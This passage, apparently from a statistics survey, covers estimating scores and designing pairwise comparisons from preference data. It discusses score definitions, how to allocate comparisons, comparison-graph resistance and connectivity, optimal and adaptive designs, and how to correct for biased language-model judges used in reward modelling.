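| Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| One probability per pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Scores defined without a model

Scores can still be useful when no model holds, if the analyst defines them as summaries of the preference probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats several such definitions together, including the Borda score, a Bradley-Terry projection and Rank Centrality. The Bradley-Terry projection fits score differences to the log-odds by least squares, weighting every pair equally. Rank Centrality is based on a hypothetical person who keeps switching from the current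 option to another, more often to options that people prefer to it. An option's score is the share of time that person spends on it.

The definitions can disagree. For the probabilities in Xing's example, they give:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Rank Centrality puts A first and the others put B first. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the scores are defined differently. Borda is suitable if the chosen option will face a random competitor. A is the better choice if the goal is to find the option that a majority prefers to each alternative.

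Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, skip scores and look for the order that agrees with the most answers, which would also put A first. They assume that all respondents lean toward the same item in each pair, though some may lean more strongly than others. This rules out Condorcet's three groups. If every lean exceeds a fixed minimum, the share of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero as answers accumulate. The order can thus be learned under assumptions too weak to improve estimates of the probabilities. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so Zhang and Chen use an approximate algorithm.

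Frauen and colleagues first predict the preference probabilities with any machine-learning method or a language model judge. They then correct the estimated scores for errors in those predictions, which gives valid confidence intervals without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Each definition of the scores fixes the weight of every pair, so the target doesn't depend on which pairs respondents compared, as the limit of a misspecified fit does. But every pair must have some chance of being compared, and pairs that respondents rarely see widen the intervals.

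## Dividing comparisons among feature cells

Most of the calculations so far assume that respondents compare all pairs of cells equally often. But a survey designer can favour some cells, and a company that records its users' choices gets whatever mix the users produce. How a fixed number of answers is divided among the cells affects the size of the errors and can change which estimator is better.

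### Comparing every cell with one reference

Suppose respondents compare options from each cell with one fixed reference option, and their answers are nearly even. Cell k gets n_k of the n comparisons. The estimated difference between its score and the reference's then has variance 4/n_k. Let w_k be the cell's weight, such as the share of future decisions that involve it. The average risk of the cell-by-cell fit is

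Σ 4w_k / n_k.

One more comparison in cell k lowers this sum by about 4w_k/n_k². At the minimum, this gain must be the same in every cell, because otherwise moving a comparison from one cell to another would help. So n_k² is proportional to w_k, and

n_k ∝ √w_k.

With this square-root rule, the average risk is 4(Σ√w_k)²/n. Here are the results for two cells with weights 0.9 and 0.1:

| Rare cell's share of comparisons | Average risk | Variance, common cell | Variance, rare cell |
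|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional to weight) | 8/n | 4.4/n | 40/n |
| 25% (square-root rule) | 6.4/n | 5.3/n | 16/n |
| 33% | 6.6/n | 6/n | 12/n |
| 50% (equal) | 8/n | 8/n | 8/n |

With K cells, proportional and equal division both give an average risk of 4K/n, whatever the weights. The square-root rule lowers this risk more when the weights are more uneven. If one cell has weight 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, it lowers the average risk from 40/n to 13.7/n.

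The average risk changes little near its minimum, so giving the rare cell more comparisons increases the average only slightly. Raising that cell's share from 25% to 33% increases the average risk by 3% and cuts the cell's variance by a quarter.

Whether to minimise the average risk or the worst cell's risk depends on the consequences of an error. A retailer loses little from a poor estimate for a product that few customers buy. If the cells are groups of patients, the average risk can be low even when the estimates for a small group are very poor, and equal division gives every group the same precision. Equal division is also the safest choice when the weights are uncertain. Suppose a designer divides the comparisons 90:10, but later decisions involve both cells equally. The average risk is then 22/n, compared with 10.7/n under the square-root rule and 8/n under equal division.

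Proportional division is best for a different goal, estimating the population's average score Σw_k s_k. The variance of the estimate is Σ4w_k²/n_k, which is lowest when n_k is proportional to w_k.

If some answers are lopsided, the variance is 1/(P(1 − P)n_k), and the rule becomes

n_k ∝ √(w_k / (P(1 − P))).

A cell that scores 4 points above or below the reference should get nearly four times as many comparisons as an equally important cell that scores the same as the reference. For log-loss, this imbalance cancels out and the simple square-root rule applies again.

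### How the division moves the crossover

The division of comparisons also affects the bias of a simple fit that gives the same two cells one shared score, when their true scores differ by a small amount g. As the number of comparisons grows, the shared score converges to the average of the two true scores, weighted by each cell's share of the comparisons. Its variance is 4/n however the comparisons are divided.

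| Rare cell's share | Risk, shared score | Risk, separate scores | Crossover for g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4/n + 0.09g² | 8/n | 178 comparisons |
| 25% | 4/n + 0.11g² | 6.4/n | 85 comparisons |
| 50% | 4/n + 0.25g² | 8/n | 64 comparisons |

The crossover comes earliest under equal division because the shared score is worse there. Half of the comparisons pull it towards a cell that has only a tenth of the weight. The separate scores have the same risk as under proportional division.

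Proportional division is therefore best for the shared score, and the square-root rule is best for the separate scores. If each fit uses its best division, the crossover is at 107 comparisons. A designer who expects to collect far fewer than that should divide them proportionally and use the shared score.

### The comparison graph

When respondents compare cells with one another, the precision of a score also depends on which pairs they compare. The comparison graph has a point for each cell and a line between any two cells that respondents compare. Its Laplacian L is a K × K matrix. The entry for two different cells is minus the share of comparisons between them, and each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that involve that cell. For any list of scores v, vᵀLv is the average squared score difference over the comparisons. In a cell-by-cell fit, the information matrix is L/4 when answers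 split nearly evenly.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, compare the graph to an electrical network in which each line is a wire that conducts better the more comparisons it represents. The effective resistance between two cells is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. When answers split nearly evenly, the variance of the estimated difference between the two cells' scores is four times this resistance.

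The usual rules for circuits then apply. If respondents compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B, the resistances add, and the variance of the estimated difference between A and B is 4/n_AC + 4/n_CB. Several routes between two cells act like parallel resistors and lower the variance. Adding a comparison never raises the resistance between any two cells.

This makes it easy to compare designs. In the table, each design spreads n nearly even comparisons equally over its lines:

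| Design | Average variance, 8 cells | Worst pair, 8 cells | Average variance, 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28/n | 28/n | 396/n |
| One cell against all others (star) | 49/n | 56/n | 784/n |
| Ring | 48/n | 64/n | 6,733/n |
| Chain | 84/n | 196/n | 13,332/n |
| Two complete groups joined by one line | 63/n | 104/n | 5,534/n |

The average over the compared pairs is 4(K − 1)/n in every design, so the differences between designs come from the pairs that are not compared directly. In a chain of 100 cells, the two end cells are linked only through the 98 cells between them.

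*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves how these errors grow with the number of cells. Summed over all K scores, the worst-case squared error is of order K²/n for a complete graph or a star, and no other design has a better rate. For a chain, a ring or two groups joined by a single link, it is at least of order K³/n and at most of order K⁴/n. The paper conjectures that the risk is proportional to the trace of the Laplacian's pseudoinverse, which would make it of order K³/n for all three designs, and proves the corresponding formula for numeric answers.

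A design can reach the best rate with only a small share of the possible pairs. In an expander graph, each cell is compared with only a few others, but no large group of cells is poorly connected to the rest. With 100 cells, a few hundred of the 4,950 possible pairs can be enough.

The authors also tested five designs on an online labour market: a complete graph, an expander, a grid, a chain and two linked groups. They ran three experiments, in which workers judged areas of circles, people's ages in photographs or distances between cities. Each experiment had 140 workers, randomly assigned to the designs. The authors fitted the scores to the answers of five workers at a time. The complete graph generally had the smallest error and the chain the largest. They caution that the results can differ from the theory when the model is wrong.

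A design with two poorly linked groups can be improved without a complete redesign. With 100 cells, the single link between the groups gets only one comparison in 2,451. The square-root rule also works here, with the link's weight determined by how many pairs depend on it. Moving 5.6% of the comparisons to the link lowers the average variance from 5,534/n to 653/n.

In a well-connected graph, it matters little which cells are compared with which. Han and colleagues show that if no pair is compared more than once, the resistance between two cells is close to 1/c₁ + 1/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of comparisons that involve each cell. The variance is then about 4/c₁ + 4/c₂, as if each cell had been compared with a common reference. The square-root rule therefore still applies to general pairings, with n_k replaced by the number of comparisons in which a cell appears. Because each comparison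 counts for two cells instead of one, comparing cells with one another takes about half as many answers as comparing them all with a reference.

### When the variance formula is not enough

Resistance describes only the random part of the error. For K cells whose scores lie in a limited range, Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every estimated score difference has an error of at most order

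√(R log K) + (log K)²/λ.

R is the resistance between the two cells, and λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian computed from comparison counts rather than shares. λ is small if the graph has a bottleneck anywhere. The second term accounts for the bias from the curved logistic function, and for some graphs it is much larger than the first.

This can happen in a survey where respondents compare each of many cells once with reference A and once with reference B. The resistance between A and B goes to zero as the number of cells grows, because every cell adds a route between them. But the estimated difference between A and B converges to twice the true difference. A cell that beats both references, or loses to both, gets an infinite score and gives no information about the difference between A and B. A cell that beats just one of them gets a score halfway between them. Among those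 cells, the log-odds of losing to A and beating B equal the true difference s(A) − s(B). The fit matches these log-odds only when half the estimated difference equals the true difference. Adding more comparisons per cell reduces this error, but adding more cells does not.

### Connectivity

The Laplacian applies to separate scores for each cell. Pukdee and colleagues generalise the idea to any class of score functions. They take two functions f and g from the class and calculate

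(average squared gap between their score differences on the comparisons) / (average variance of f − g over the test responses to each prompt).

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If it is low, two functions can nearly agree on everything respondents compared and still disagree on the test responses. The upper bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

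For one score per cell and a uniform test distribution, connectivity is K times the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. With eight cells, connectivity is 2.3 for a complete graph and 0.17 for a chain. The bound is therefore 13 times larger for the chain than for the complete graph, although the average variance is only three times larger. Connectivity measures the worst direction, which may contribute little to the average.

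To test the theory, the researchers used artificial data like those in their projection experiment and changed how they sampled the losing response. They drew it with probability proportional to exp(α × score) and adjusted the distribution of winners so that the true scores stayed the same. The losing responses are mostly poor when α is negative (easy negatives) and mostly good when α is positive (hard negatives).

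| α | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| −16 | 0.03 |
| −4 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 3.97 |
| 0 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.006 |

The peak is at α = −0.5 because winners and losers together cover the whole range of scores there. Winners follow the same formula with α + 1 in place of α, so at −0.5 the losers lean towards low scores exactly as much as the winners lean towards high ones. At α = 16, winners and losers are almost all top responses.

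Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. In a further experiment, Pukdee and colleagues chose the distribution of losers to maximise connectivity. This raised connectivity whether the true scores were close together or far apart, but improved accuracy only when they were far apart. When the scores were close, noise was the main problem, and better coverage couldn't compensate for it.

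They also measured connectivity on four public preference datasets. From each, they took 10,000 pairs and fitted a linear head to embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four fits on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with an existing reward model as the judge. The margin is the typical size of the fitted score differences.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
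|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The two safety datasets' low connectivity is consistent with their low accuracy, and SHP did better despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's value is 0.0009. Estimating the smallest of 4,096 eigenvalues from 10,000 pairs is difficult, so the measure is better suited to spotting a serious mismatch than to ranking similar datasets.

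### Comparing answers to different prompts

Reward-model datasets usually pair two responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph has a separate piece for each prompt. Only shared features link these pieces. Comparing responses to different prompts would connect these pieces directly.

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts also produces more reliable answers. These responses tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, so judges make fewer mistakes. In the paper's experiments, comparisons across prompts led to better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were very similar, and small when they were diverse.

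These judgements came from an existing reward model, which can put any two responses on one scale. People may find it much harder to decide whether a good poem is better than a good bug fix. Cross-prompt judgements also depend partly on which prompt is easier to answer well, which is irrelevant if the scores will only be used to choose among responses to the same prompt. A misspecified model may lose accuracy within prompts by fitting the differences between them. Cross-prompt comparisons are promising, but the case for them is incomplete without experiments on human judges.

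### The best comparisons for a linear fit

A linear fit uses the same weights in every cell, so it doesn't need comparisons in every cell. Take one feature x that runs from −1 to 1. When answers split nearly evenly, the variance of its weight is 4/n divided by the average squared difference in x, where n is the number of comparisons. If respondents compare only the two extremes, the squared difference is always 4 and the variance is 1/n. For random pairs, the squared difference averages 2/3 and the variance is 6/n, so they need six times as many answers to reach the same variance.

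But comparing only the extremes reveals nothing about curvature. If the true score is βx + γx², the curved part has the same value at −1 and 1 and cancels out. Adding the midpoint solves this:

| Comparisons | Variance of β | Variance of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Extremes only | 1/n | not identifiable |
| 90% extremes, 10% midpoint against an extreme | 1.08/n | 40/n |
| All three pairs equally | 2/n | 6/n |
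| Random pairs | 6/n | 22.5/n |

Assigning 10% of the comparisons to the midpoint raises the variance of the estimated weight by only 8%. Dividing the comparisons equally among all three pairs gives better estimates of both parameters than choosing pairs at random, but only random pairs could reveal a more complicated curve.

The same conflict arises with interactions. In the example with three two-valued attributes, comparing opposite profiles, which differ in all three attributes, estimates the linear weights most efficiently. Each weight then has variance 1/n, against 3/n if the profiles differ in a single attribute. But when two attributes both change sign, their product stays the same, so these comparisons contain no information about two-way interactions, and an analyst can't use them to check whether the linear model is wrong to leave those interactions out. They also split the eight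 cells into four unconnected pairs, which makes a cell-by-cell fit impossible.

Extreme comparisons also stop being efficient when the feature has a strong effect, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. The information about the weight is the squared feature difference times P(1 − P). For a single feature, it is highest when the scores differ by 2.4 points, where 92% of respondents agree. Close comparisons are the most informative only when the feature difference is fixed, so an analyst who can choose the difference should accept fairly lopsided answers to get a larger one.

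### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

When items have several features, a comparison can be informative about one weight but not another, so the designer needs a criterion that combines the information about all the weights. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes the two most common criteria. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights, or equivalently maximises the determinant of the information matrix. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of the estimated score difference across candidate pairs.

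Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that both criteria lead to the same designs in an ordinary linear model, and this also holds here when answers are nearly even. The lowest possible worst-pair variance is 4p/n, because the worst pair's variance can't be below the average over the compared pairs. With one score per cell, comparing every pair equally often reaches this limit.

If answers are lopsided, the information matrix depends on the unknown weights. A designer can estimate the weights from a small pilot survey and use those estimates to plan the rest.

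### Designs that allow for a wrong model

D-optimal and G-optimal designs are chosen only to reduce variance. If the model is wrong, the choice of pairs also changes what the fit converges to. Suppose the true score is βx + κx³, the analyst fits a straight line, and the scores will be used on random pairs. The best slope for those pairs is β + 0.6κ, but comparing only the extremes gives a slope of β + κ.

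| Comparisons | Variance of slope | Limit of slope | Risk on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 against 1 | 1/n | β + κ | 0.67/n + 0.152κ² |
| Random pairs | 6/n | β + 0.6κ | 4/n + 0.046κ² |
| −0.775 against 0.775 | 1.7/n | β + 0.6κ | 1.1/n + 0.046κ² |

For κ = 0.2, comparing the extremes beats comparing random pairs up to about 780 comparisons. After that, the bias from the poor choice of pairs outweighs the lower variance.

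Moving both points inward to ±0.775 gives the best slope and still keeps the variance low. The squared feature value there is 0.6, which gives the cubic part the right influence on the slope. From about 100 comparisons onward, this design has lower risk than comparing the extremes.

Box and Draper developed this approach for numeric measurements in 1959. They found that when variance and bias are of similar size, the best design is close to the one that minimises bias alone. The approach protects only against the kinds of error the designer has considered. Comparing −0.775 with 0.775 still can't detect a quadratic curve, so some comparisons with the midpoint are useful.

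### Choosing the next comparison from earlier answers

A designer can also collect answers in batches, choosing each batch of comparisons based on earlier answers. The best choice depends heavily on how the scores will be used.

Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred response in every pair, so they start from confidence intervals for the score differences. If an interval runs from 2 to 4, the better response is already clear, and narrowing the interval would waste answers. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 includes zero, so more answers are needed to tell which response is better. A G-optimal design would still prioritise the first pair because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun instead divide each pair's standard error by the size of its score difference and choose the comparisons that minimise the largest ratio. The true differences are unknown, so their algorithm estimates them in rounds.

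They also propose a simpler rule, which asks next about the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated score difference|.

In one example, each of p pairs depends on a different weight, and all the weights are 1 except for one small weight ε. A G-optimal method spreads its questions over all the pairs and needs about p/ε² answers, ignoring logarithms and constants. The simpler rule soon concentrates on the difficult pair, the one with weight ε, and needs about p + 1/ε². With p = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 200 answers instead of 10,000.

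On a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, this rule consistently ordered more held-out pairs correctly than five alternatives. The fitted model was a linear head on Gemma 2 embeddings, and each batch had 50 pairs. A D-optimal rule did well at first but then improved little. A rule that always asked about the pair with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and caught up later. When the fitted models picked the best of eight responses, the new rule also did better on average, although its lead over the D-optimal rule was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

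Adaptive selection complicates the statistics because the confidence intervals in Zhao and Jun's theory require that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers. Their algorithm with guarantees therefore collects new answers for all the selected pairs at the end and fits the final model only to those. Both methods also assume that the linear model is correct.

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, look for the best language model for each prompt. They first compare random pairs of models, then select each pair with probability proportional to its estimated P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one model beats the other. They therefore select a pair with estimated even odds about 2.8 times as often as a pair in which one model has an estimated 90% chance of winning.

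The square-root rule for squared error instead assigns more comparisons to lopsided contests. If two equally important cells are each compared with a reference, the one with 90:10 odds should get 1.7 times as many comparisons as the one with even odds. Both recommendations make sense because finding a winner requires resolving close contests, while measuring a large gap accurately takes many answers. An analyst who later wants to use the scores as quantities should not rely on a sample designed to find the winner.

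Roy and colleagues also allow for preferences that no score function fits. Like Frauen and colleagues, they define the scores by a projection with fixed weights for the pairs. They then correct the estimates using the difference between each answer and its predicted probability, divided by the probability of selecting that pair, so answers about rarely selected pairs get more weight. The regret of the final choice shrinks like 1/√T in the number of comparisons T, which matches their lower bound. Their method needs only fairly accurate estimates of the preference probabilities and doesn't require a linear model.

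### Mixing human answers with language-model judges

Language models can supply many comparisons cheaply, but their preferences differ from people's. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why correcting a model used as a judge in advance may not be enough. The judge's errors can cancel out over an ordinary mix of comparisons, but an active design changes the mix, so the errors no longer cancel.

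They estimate the human weights and the judge's bias together. For human answers, the log-odds are θᵀd, where d is the vector of feature differences and θ the vector of weights. For the judge, they are θᵀd + aᵀW, where W describes how the judge may deviate from people on that pair and a is unknown. The information that the judge's answers provide about θ is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. Suppose there is one weight and one bias, and their effects on the judge's answers have a correlation of 0.9. Then 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the information remains, so 1,000 judge answers are worth 190 answers from a judge with known bias. This would happen if a judge liked long responses for their own sake and the longer response in most pairs was also the more thorough one. Pairs in which the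 shorter response is more thorough would be much more useful.

Du and colleagues use a design that selects pairs to maximise the remaining information, giving more weight to errors that would change the behaviour of a language model trained on the scores. They tested it on 49,635 recorded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges, 32 to 512 new human answers and 256 to 1,024 judge answers. They measured regret against scores fitted to separate human data.

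| Rule for choosing pairs | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain answers | 13.4 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.9 | 58.2% |
| Same design, ignoring the overlap with judge bias | 2.8 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.5 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' design | 2.0 | 58.3% |

The new design had 29% less regret than the version that ignored the overlap, but it barely improved predictions of human choices. Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain answers did much worse than choosing at random, which suggests that such comparisons are not the best for every purpose.

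The design also depends on a good description of how the judge may deviate. Du and colleagues learn this description from earlier comparisons that have both human and judge answers. With n new judge answers and m earlier comparisons, the expected loss is approximately one constant divided by n plus another divided by m. In a simulation with 960 judge answers and 960 human answers, the design that ignored the overlap did better than the new design when m was small. The two were about equal when m was close to 960, and the new design did better when m was twice that.
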